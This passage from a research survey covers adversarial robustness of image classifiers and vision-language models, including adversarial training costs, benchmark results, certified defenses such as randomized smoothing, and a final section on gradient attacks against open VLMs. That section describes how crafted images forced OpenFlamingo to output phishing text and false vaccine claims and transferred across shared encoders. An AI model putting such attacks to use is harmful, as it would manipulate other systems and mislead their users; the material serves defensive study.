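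Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, the training program starts from a random change within the budget and takes several PGD steps, usually ten, against the current weights. It then holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Because the weights keep changing, an old adversarial example may no longer fool the model, so the program computes a new one each time it reuses an image.

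The TRADES variant splits the loss into two terms:

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalize the model when an attack changes its answer. A larger β puts more weight on stable answers relative to clean accuracy.

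The repeated attacks greatly increase the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass computes the model's output once. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one to compute the output and two for backpropagation. A PGD step takes about 2, because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. TRADES adds 1 unit for a pass over the clean images before the attack, 2 for computing the loss, and 4 for the final backpropagation on clean and attacked images together. The total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of an ordinary step. With $k$ attack steps the total is $2k+7$, so even a five-step attack requires almost six times the ordinary computation.

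Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that adversarial training of one large network takes more than 16 days on four GPUs, even with the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

An undefended network classifies almost no attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained got 44% right, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, and by 2023 the best published model got 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. As of July 2026, the top entry in *VanillaBench* is MeanSparse, a 2024 model with 75.28%.

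These numbers are comparable because *RobustBench* runs AutoAttack on every model and restricts which kinds of model may enter. It also has separate rankings for ℓ2 attacks and for common corruptions such as blur. The newest model on *RobustBench* dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*. The public record therefore shows no progress for about two years, which could mean that researchers have hit a limit or that they have stopped submitting models.

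MeanSparse's robust accuracy of 75.28% is a large improvement on zero, but it is not enough protection against a determined attacker. The model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, so AutoAttack succeeds on about one in five of the images the model would otherwise get right.

On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. The 30 models in *VanillaBench* have an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. The best, a version of MeanSparse built on a large vision transformer, reaches 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. (A caption in the paper gives the top of the range as 64%, which doesn't match the paper's results for individual models.) On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 is 44.78%.

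Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 seems to come from more data and larger networks. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) reran standard adversarial training on two modest-sized networks and got 44.4% and 46.1% under AutoAttack, hardly better than the original result. Recent record-holders were trained on images from generative models, as many as 50 million of them before 2024, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training photographs. The 73.71% model was trained on 500 million synthetic samples, drawn from 300 million different images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained another network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7%, which would have been a record a year earlier.

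Debenedetti and colleagues tried to separate the causes by training 320 models with different combinations of network size, loss, number of attack steps and other settings. They then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from these settings. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. This fits the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues on data and of Bubeck and Sellke on parameters.

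### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy an ordinary model would achieve. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points their clean accuracy falls, on average, below each of three reference points.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below median ordinary model | Below same architecture |
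| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

How much accuracy a robust model appears to lose depends on the reference chosen. MeanSparse scores 78.80% on ImageNet, which is 12.2 points below the best ordinary model but only 3.8 below the median. The comparison with the best ordinary model, which scores 91.0%, measures how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing robustness over any other available model, but part of that gap comes from a better architecture or more data. The median depends on which models are listed, and the ImageNet list includes one that scores only 38.1% because it was trained on very few examples.

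Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but two of the comparison's flaws probably make the drop in accuracy on unaltered images look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on extra data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had. For some ImageNet networks, the accuracy figure for the ordinary model comes from an older training recipe, although a better one exists.

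The last column counts only models whose exact architecture has an ordinary accuracy to compare against, which leaves 41, 9, 10 and 30 models in the four tracks. For the others, *VanillaBench* substitutes a related architecture, and this seems to have gone wrong on CIFAR-100. It lists the top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That is the same figure it gives for that substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Including the substitutes raises the average CIFAR-100 gap from 14.0 to 17.5 points, and the smaller figure is more believable.

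A small gap in accuracy can also mean a large relative difference in error rates. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the robust model MeanSparse has an error rate of 6.4%, about 13 times the 0.5% of the best ordinary model.

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem raises the question of whether this drop in clean accuracy is unavoidable. When the network and data stay the same, raising one kind of accuracy does seem to lower the other. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adding the clean images to the training loss of a small network raised its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.3% but lowered its robust accuracy from 44.4% to 40.1%.

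However, clean accuracy and robustness can improve together across different set-ups. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points more than the full set of 98. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy must therefore come from a shortage of data, parameters or good training methods. The remaining gap could reflect a real conflict between the two goals, but these measurements can't show how much of it does.

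The training method in *Generalist++* also raises both clean and robust accuracy on the same small network, to 89.1% and 46.1%. It trains two copies of the network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, averages their weights, and periodically restarts both from the average. Some of the gain may come from the averaging, which Debenedetti and colleagues found to matter when a model trains without synthetic data. The method's gains were smaller on ImageNet, about 1.5 points of clean and 0.9 points of robust accuracy on one network.

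### What more computing power would buy

If data and network size explain most of the progress, increasing them further might solve the problem. Two studies have tested this by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it.

Debenedetti and colleagues used their 320 CIFAR-10 models, the largest of which had 266 million parameters. They measured training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), sorted the models into 19 ranges of compute, and took the best robust accuracy in each range. The curve that fitted these best results was

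$$\text{accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Going from 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times as much compute. The exponent is rounded, but even an exponent of 0.015 would require about 75,000 times as much compute.

Yet other researchers had already reached 71% when the study appeared, without using 20 million times as much compute. The best of the study's 320 models scored 60.14%, and none trained on more than a million synthetic images, whereas the leading models used up to 50 million. The law describes what happens when a developer uses larger networks, longer training and more attack steps but keeps the dataset small.

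Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier result. With what they believed was the same set-up, their model scored 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%, and checking the code and settings didn't explain the difference. By their scaling law, an improvement of that size would take more than a hundredfold increase in compute. They trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much of the variation between their models is due to chance.

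Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with the network. They carried out 238 training runs with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images per run. The images came from seven sources of different quality. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, their main formula for the loss of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images would be

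$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E$ is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Lower-quality images raise $E$ and change how much adding data helps.

The formula was useful for short extrapolations. It indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget and should have been trained on more images. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget then scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Applying the formula with more compute produced the 73.71% model.

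The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about the same on the benchmark, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. That much computation would take 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024 about 3,000 years, and is at least 100 million times the total for one of the team's own largest runs.

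This extrapolation assumes that a curve fitted to small runs continues unchanged over many more orders of magnitude, that the synthetic images become perfect, and that nobody finds a better architecture or training method. The plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler formula with no floor on the loss. For one source of images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the two formulas with a floor put the lowest possible loss on those images at 0.55 or 0.56. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs don't show whether there is a floor.

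The forecast of thousands of years is best read as a reason to stop relying on the current recipe. It is weak evidence about when the problem might be solved, because new methods keep changing the curve. MeanSparse, for example, has the same architecture as the 73.71% model but scores 1.6 points higher with a technique applied after training.

### The human ceiling

A target of 100% robust accuracy makes sense only if every attacked image still matches its label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team, working without a time limit, classified the attacked images and then the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

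The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people were also right on all 7,371 images the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

In some cases the attack had changed the picture enough to mislead a person. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the attack may have made the pictures look like a different class. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

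The model's corrected score is probably too high, because the correction removes only images the model got wrong. Nobody checked the 7,371 images it got right, some of which may also be invalid. The estimate for people is also uncertain, because it relies on three colleagues who knew the project and assumes they would have made no mistakes where the model made none. They also misclassified roughly a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack can't have caused all of their errors. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognize even without an attack.

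The 90% figure also doesn't measure the robust accuracy of human vision, because AutoAttack targeted a network, not the people. The study shows more firmly that attacking a robust model at 8/255 on very small images can change what the picture shows, so a perfect benchmark score would require the model to give labels that people consider wrong. Early checks by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case adversarial training teaches the model some wrong labels.

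### Whether ordinary scale helps

Most large vision models never undergo adversarial training. Training on more data might still make them more robust, since billions of photographs contain far more variation than CIFAR-10. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, with training sets ranging from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models were trained on labeled images (supervised), some on images alone (self-supervised), and some by matching images with captions (contrastive, the method behind CLIP).

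The study used six kinds of alteration: random shifts in color and brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, common corruptions such as noise, and artistic versions of the same objects. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, then averaged this attack success rate over the six kinds.

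Models with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average, but larger training sets usually go with larger models. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the rate by 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. On that estimate, increasing the training data about 18,000-fold, from the smallest set in the study to the largest, would lower the rate by only two points if model size stayed the same.

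Data quality may matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures. SigLIP models trained on 155 times as many images did almost as well, and many CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their training sets. The training method made less difference, with average attack success rates of 27.9% for contrastive, 28.4% for self-supervised and 34.3% for supervised models. Because these comparisons are between existing models that differ in several ways at once, they can only suggest causes.

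They also provide little evidence about adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nobody computed the alterations from the gradient of the model under test, and many are plainly visible. Szegedy and colleagues' test with random noise showed that a model can tolerate such changes and still fail under attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their results can't be compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench. The results do show that larger models cope better with unusual pictures, which helps against an attacker who can't compute stronger alterations.

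### Attacks that differ from the training attack

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist a particular set of changes, but an attacker can choose others. Even the two standard budgets on CIFAR-10 allow quite different attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by 8 levels each, an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, rules that out but lets the attacker change a single value by 128 levels, 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. A model trained against one budget has therefore not been trained on many of the changes the other allows.

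Wang and colleagues tested several training methods against both budgets. The table shows results under AutoAttack for the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 128/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training (ℓ∞ only) | 87.3% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Average of the losses under both attacks | 87.6% | 45.6% | 63.0% |
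| Multi Steepest Descent (both attacks) | 86.3% | 46.7% | 67.1% |
| Generalist (ℓ∞ and clean images) | 91.0% | 52.9% | 59.0% |
| Generalist (ℓ∞ and ℓ2) | 88.1% | 53.3% | 68.1% |

The two robust columns use budgets of different severity, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. In the ℓ2 column, standard training provides some resistance to ℓ2 attacks despite not training on them, but it scores 9 to 14 points below the three methods that did. Training against both attacks reduced this network's ℓ∞ robustness little or not at all. On the smaller network, averaging the two losses reduced ℓ∞ robustness by about 5 points.

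A real attacker would use whichever attack works on a given image. Wang and colleagues instead average the two robust accuracies, which gives standard training a combined score of 50.0%. If a model had to withstand both attacks on each image, standard training would score at most 46.1%, the lower of the two accuracies, and less if the weaker attack succeeded on any image where the stronger one failed.

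Image changes that no ℓp budget describes cause similar problems. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained three copies of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with colored geometric patterns laid over half of the images. Their robustness extended to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new color schemes. One copy came close to human accuracy on a pattern more severe than those in its training. Six people classified more than 93% of these images correctly at every pattern strength, while the best models failed at the highest strength on about 13% of the images that people recognized. The training greatly narrowed the gap between models and people, but only for colors like those in the training images.

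A larger comparison, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri, it found that the models do worse than random guessing if the attacker can choose the most damaging attack, even though their average performance across attacks had been improving. The test is severe because one success is enough and the strongest settings may alter an image considerably, but it still shows that a high score against one attack is a poor guide to performance against another.

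Developers can retrain a model whenever a new kind of attack appears. Talluri describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues, tested on more than 100 combinations, that does this while preserving resistance to earlier attacks. But the model remains exposed until someone identifies the new attack, and the method does not guarantee resistance to kinds of attack the model has not been trained on.

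## Guarantees proved for individual models

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist untried attacks. A certificate is a proof, for one model and one image, that no change smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, alters the model's answer. The proof covers all attacks within that radius, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Researchers report certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If attacks leave a model with 60% accuracy and proofs cover 40% of the images, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, because the remaining 20% of images have neither a successful attack nor a proof.

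### Bounds computed layer by layer

Exact methods determine whether a given network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and networks of that size are too small for ImageNet. Most methods are therefore conservative. They either prove that an image is safe or decline to answer, and they sometimes decline when the image is safe.

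Bound propagation computes conservative limits on a network's scores, starting from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget. For each weighted sum in the first layer, it finds the upper limit by using the highest pixel value where the weight is positive and the lowest where the weight is negative. It finds the lower limit by doing the reverse. It then sets any negative limits to zero, as the network does with negative sums, and repeats the calculation for each later layer up to the scores. If the lower limit for the chosen label's score is above the upper limit for every other label's score, no allowed change can alter the answer.

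These ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units in the first layer both copy it. If a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. Bound propagation treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers tend to widen these ranges further, so in a deep network the final ranges can overlap even if the image has no adversarial example nearby.

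The Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change, provides a simpler certificate. If a two-way classifier chooses its label by the sign of a score $f(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $K$, then no change to $x$ shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can reverse the sign. Computing the exact constant is infeasible for large networks, so researchers usually multiply the limits for the individual layers. AlexNet's product is about 800,000, so a score of 10 would be certified only against changes shorter than 0.0000125.

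*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this with a network in which no layer can magnify a change. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and the product of the limits is 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by a small rotation, which takes little computation to approximate, and replace convolutions with a step that shifts some of the features to neighboring positions.

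Hu and colleagues scaled the design to between 1 and 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-based models at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The guarantee is deterministic, and computing it takes only one run of the model. However, it requires a special architecture. They left out attention, a central component of most VLMs, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

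### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's outputs on noisy images. The defender makes many copies of an image $x$, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

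Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this procedure. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and 1% "gibbon". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16. With a 90% to 10% vote, it would be 0.64.

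The proof uses the network whose vote an attacker could change most easily. For two classes, that network is linear, with a boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length $d$ reduces its share of "panda" votes to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, a change of length 1 lowers the share from 99% to 63%, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Every other network with the same initial vote keeps at least as large a share, so the radius of 1.16 holds for all of them. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the linear network fails at 1.16.

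The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about 167 times the certified radius in the example. An attacker's small change barely alters the mix of noisy images that the network votes on.

### The number of model calls

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class. They then classify 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus that limit as an upper limit on $p_B$. If the lower limit is below one half, the program gives no answer. The proof therefore depends on an estimate, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is too large.

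A smaller sample gives a smaller radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.15. If 99 of 100 agree, it is only about 0.67, because the estimate of $p_A$ is less certain. Even if every copy agrees, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, or 1.5σ with 100.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may also be able to make the vote so close that the program abstains, which would disrupt a service that needs an answer every time.

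### Certified accuracy since 2019

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this step and obtained much better results without training anything. They ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy instead of using its usual many small steps. This was faster and made the classifier more accurate, possibly because the extra steps lose information about the original image.

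At high noise levels, the diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise badly and produces an image far from the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a method like PGD to search for noise that leads to especially misleading images, then train the classifier on those images. A poor training method could lower the certified accuracy but would not invalidate the certificates, because the theorem holds regardless of how the classifier was made.

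*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the tradeoff in choosing how much noise to add. More noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but leaves many images unrecognizable. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 86.6% accuracy with σ = 0.25 but no certificates at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% of images at that radius, but its accuracy was only 48.0%. The method therefore uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image. An attacker could try to change that choice, so the method certifies it by smoothing too. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise choice and the classification.

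The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at different ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

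Each of the first three rows gives the best result at each radius across different noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in any of those rows. The last row describes one system, which partly explains why its figures are lower.

Part of the improvement between 2019 and 2022 came from a stronger classifier and more training data, since accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 67% to 82.8% for the models certified at a radius of 0.5. At the same radius, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74 of 100 ImageNet images, compared with 68 when they ran the 2022 method with fine-tuning. Because they tested only 100 images, each of their figures has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

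The results on CIFAR-10 are similar:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, with fine-tuning | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Comparisons between papers are approximate here. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the fine-tuned 2022 method with a smaller classifier on 500 images, it scored 42.8% at a radius of 1, well above the 35.5% originally reported. Their own training method scored about 4 points higher than that rerun.

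The newer methods still need thousands of model calls per image. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at their reported speed of 825 images per second. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, which took 14 seconds with standard smoothing and 23 seconds with the network that chooses the noise level.

### What a certificate leaves out

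These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in most attack research. Changing every color value in a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the ImageNet table. At a radius of 0.5, where certified accuracy is highest, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can shift each color value by only a third of a brightness level.

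On CIFAR-10, changing every color value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The system built by Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained model classifies about 75% correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. These figures describe different models, and the ℓ2 certificate also covers larger changes concentrated in fewer pixels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Still, a developer who wants protection at this budget currently has to choose between high accuracy that nobody can prove and a guarantee for only a small share of images.

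A certificate covers only changes of a specified kind within its radius. A printed sticker can completely change a few hundred pixels, and a slight rotation can change nearly every pixel value, so both can fall outside that guarantee. Researchers have extended smoothing to other distances and to geometric transformations, but each extension still covers only the changes it was designed for.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If 99% of the noisy copies of a panda get the label "gibbon", the same calculation certifies "gibbon" at a radius of 1.16. Testers know the correct labels, so they can exclude such cases from certified accuracy. A deployed system does not have the labels, but it can compute the radius around the image it receives. If that radius is larger than any change an attacker could have made, the original image would have received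 the same answer.

### Free-text answers

Certificates are fairly simple to extend to CLIP when it is used as a classifier. CLIP compares an image's vector with those of several candidate captions and picks the closest, so a defender can take a vote over noisy copies of the image as usual. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, describe two such methods. Open-Vocabulary Certification reuses earlier computations to speed up certification when a user supplies new captions. PromptSmooth learns text prompts that keep a medical VLM accurate on noisy images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that certifying a whole system, including the part that writes the answer, "remains challenging".

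One difficulty is deciding when a written answer has changed. A VLM might respond to noisy copies of a red traffic light with "stop", "you should stop" and "the light is red, so stop". If each wording counts as a separate class, the votes split, possibly leaving no class with a majority. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, propose three ways to reduce answers to a manageable number of classes. A robot's model can choose from a fixed list of actions, such as moving forward or stopping. A moderation system can classify each answer as harmful or harmless. For other questions, a second language model can compare each new answer with the earlier ones and count those with the same meaning together.

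The judge makes mistakes, so the theory has to allow for them. If there are two kinds of answer and the judge mistakes each for the other with probability $e$, then a share $q$ of votes as counted by the judge corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With $q$ = 0.90 and $e$ = 0.05, the true share is 0.94. More generally, if $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below one half, the true share is at least $q$, so the defender can use $q$ in the radius formula without knowing the judge's exact error rate.

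This depends heavily on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose 45% of a model's answers to noisy images are harmless and 55% are harmful, and the judge mistakes a fifth of the harmful ones for harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. It counts 56% as harmless, so the defender certifies "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. The certificate correctly guarantees only that the judge's wrong majority verdict won't change within the radius.

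The computation needed for sampling is a bigger obstacle for VLMs than for classifiers, because the model must write a complete answer for each noisy copy. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough with little loss, though small samples still can't certify large radii. They tested the approach against image attacks designed to make VLMs produce harmful answers. Their guarantee covers changes to the image while the text prompt stays fixed, so it doesn't protect a system if the attacker can also write part of the prompt.

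## Laboratory attacks and defenses on open vision-language models

Because certificates for VLMs are still so limited, most evidence about their robustness comes from attacks on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Why the weakness carries over

Putting a language model behind the image encoder doesn't protect the image from attack, as NVIDIA's traffic-light attack showed. An attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and change their values by tiny amounts. The attacker can also target the encoder's output vector instead of the model's written answer.

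When CLIP works as a classifier, each class has a caption $t_k$, such as "A photo of a panda". With $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, CLIP picks the caption whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write this as

$$\arg\max_k \; \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

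An attacker who wants CLIP to match an image $x$ with something else looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \cos(\phi(x+\delta), v)$$

The target $v$ can be the vector of any caption or any other picture. PGD works on this objective exactly as it does on a classifier's loss.

A small change in similarity can change CLIP's prediction, because CLIP divides the similarities by a small temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the temperature is 0.01, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 with "panda" and 0.20 with "gibbon". The difference of 0.05 becomes 5, which gives "panda" a probability of 99.3%. An attack that swaps the two similarities gives "gibbon" 99.3% instead.

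Many VLMs reuse the same CLIP encoder, so an image that fools one can fool others. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two open VLMs with the same encoder but different language models. They measured caption quality with the CIDEr score, which compares a model's wording with captions written by people. The worst score is 0, and good models can exceed 100. Images attacked on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's score from about 115 to 25.5, and images attacked on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's from about 80 to 8.3. An attacker may therefore need to know only which encoder a system uses.

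Some encoders also place sounds and other inputs in the same vector space as images and text. An attacker could apply the objective above to the values of a recording instead of pixel values, trying to move the sound's vector toward that of an unrelated picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, mention early work that attacked multimodal models through both images and audio. That work did not limit the size of the changes, so people would notice them.

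Other models merge image and text from the first layer and have no separate encoder, so the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole model, which takes more memory. If the model first converts each piece of the image into one of a fixed list of tokens, a tiny change usually leaves the token the same, and the gradient disappears as it does with the rounding defense described earlier. Approximations like those of Athalye and colleagues should get around this, so in principle early merging increases the computation an attack needs but does not prevent it.

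### Attacks on the whole model and on the encoder alone

Schlarmann and Hein attacked a version of OpenFlamingo with 9 billion parameters. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To force a caption $\hat{y}$ of $m$ tokens, they minimized

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l},\, z,\, x+\delta)$$

where $z$ is the text prompt and $\hat{y}_{<l}$ is the part of the caption before token $l$. For an untargeted attack, they maximized the same sum for a correct caption.

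The untargeted attack lowered the model's CIDEr score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions randomly shuffled among the photographs score about 3, higher than the model's captions at 4/255. The targeted attack made the model write "Please reset your password" on 52% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. It made the model write a longer false statement about vaccine side effects on 4% of images at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

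These rates depend heavily on how long the attack runs. In a separate test on 100 images at 1/255, the targeted attack succeeded on none of the images with 10 steps, 12% with 100 steps, and 83% with 5,000 steps. A test limited to 10 steps would therefore have made the model look resistant to targeted attacks.

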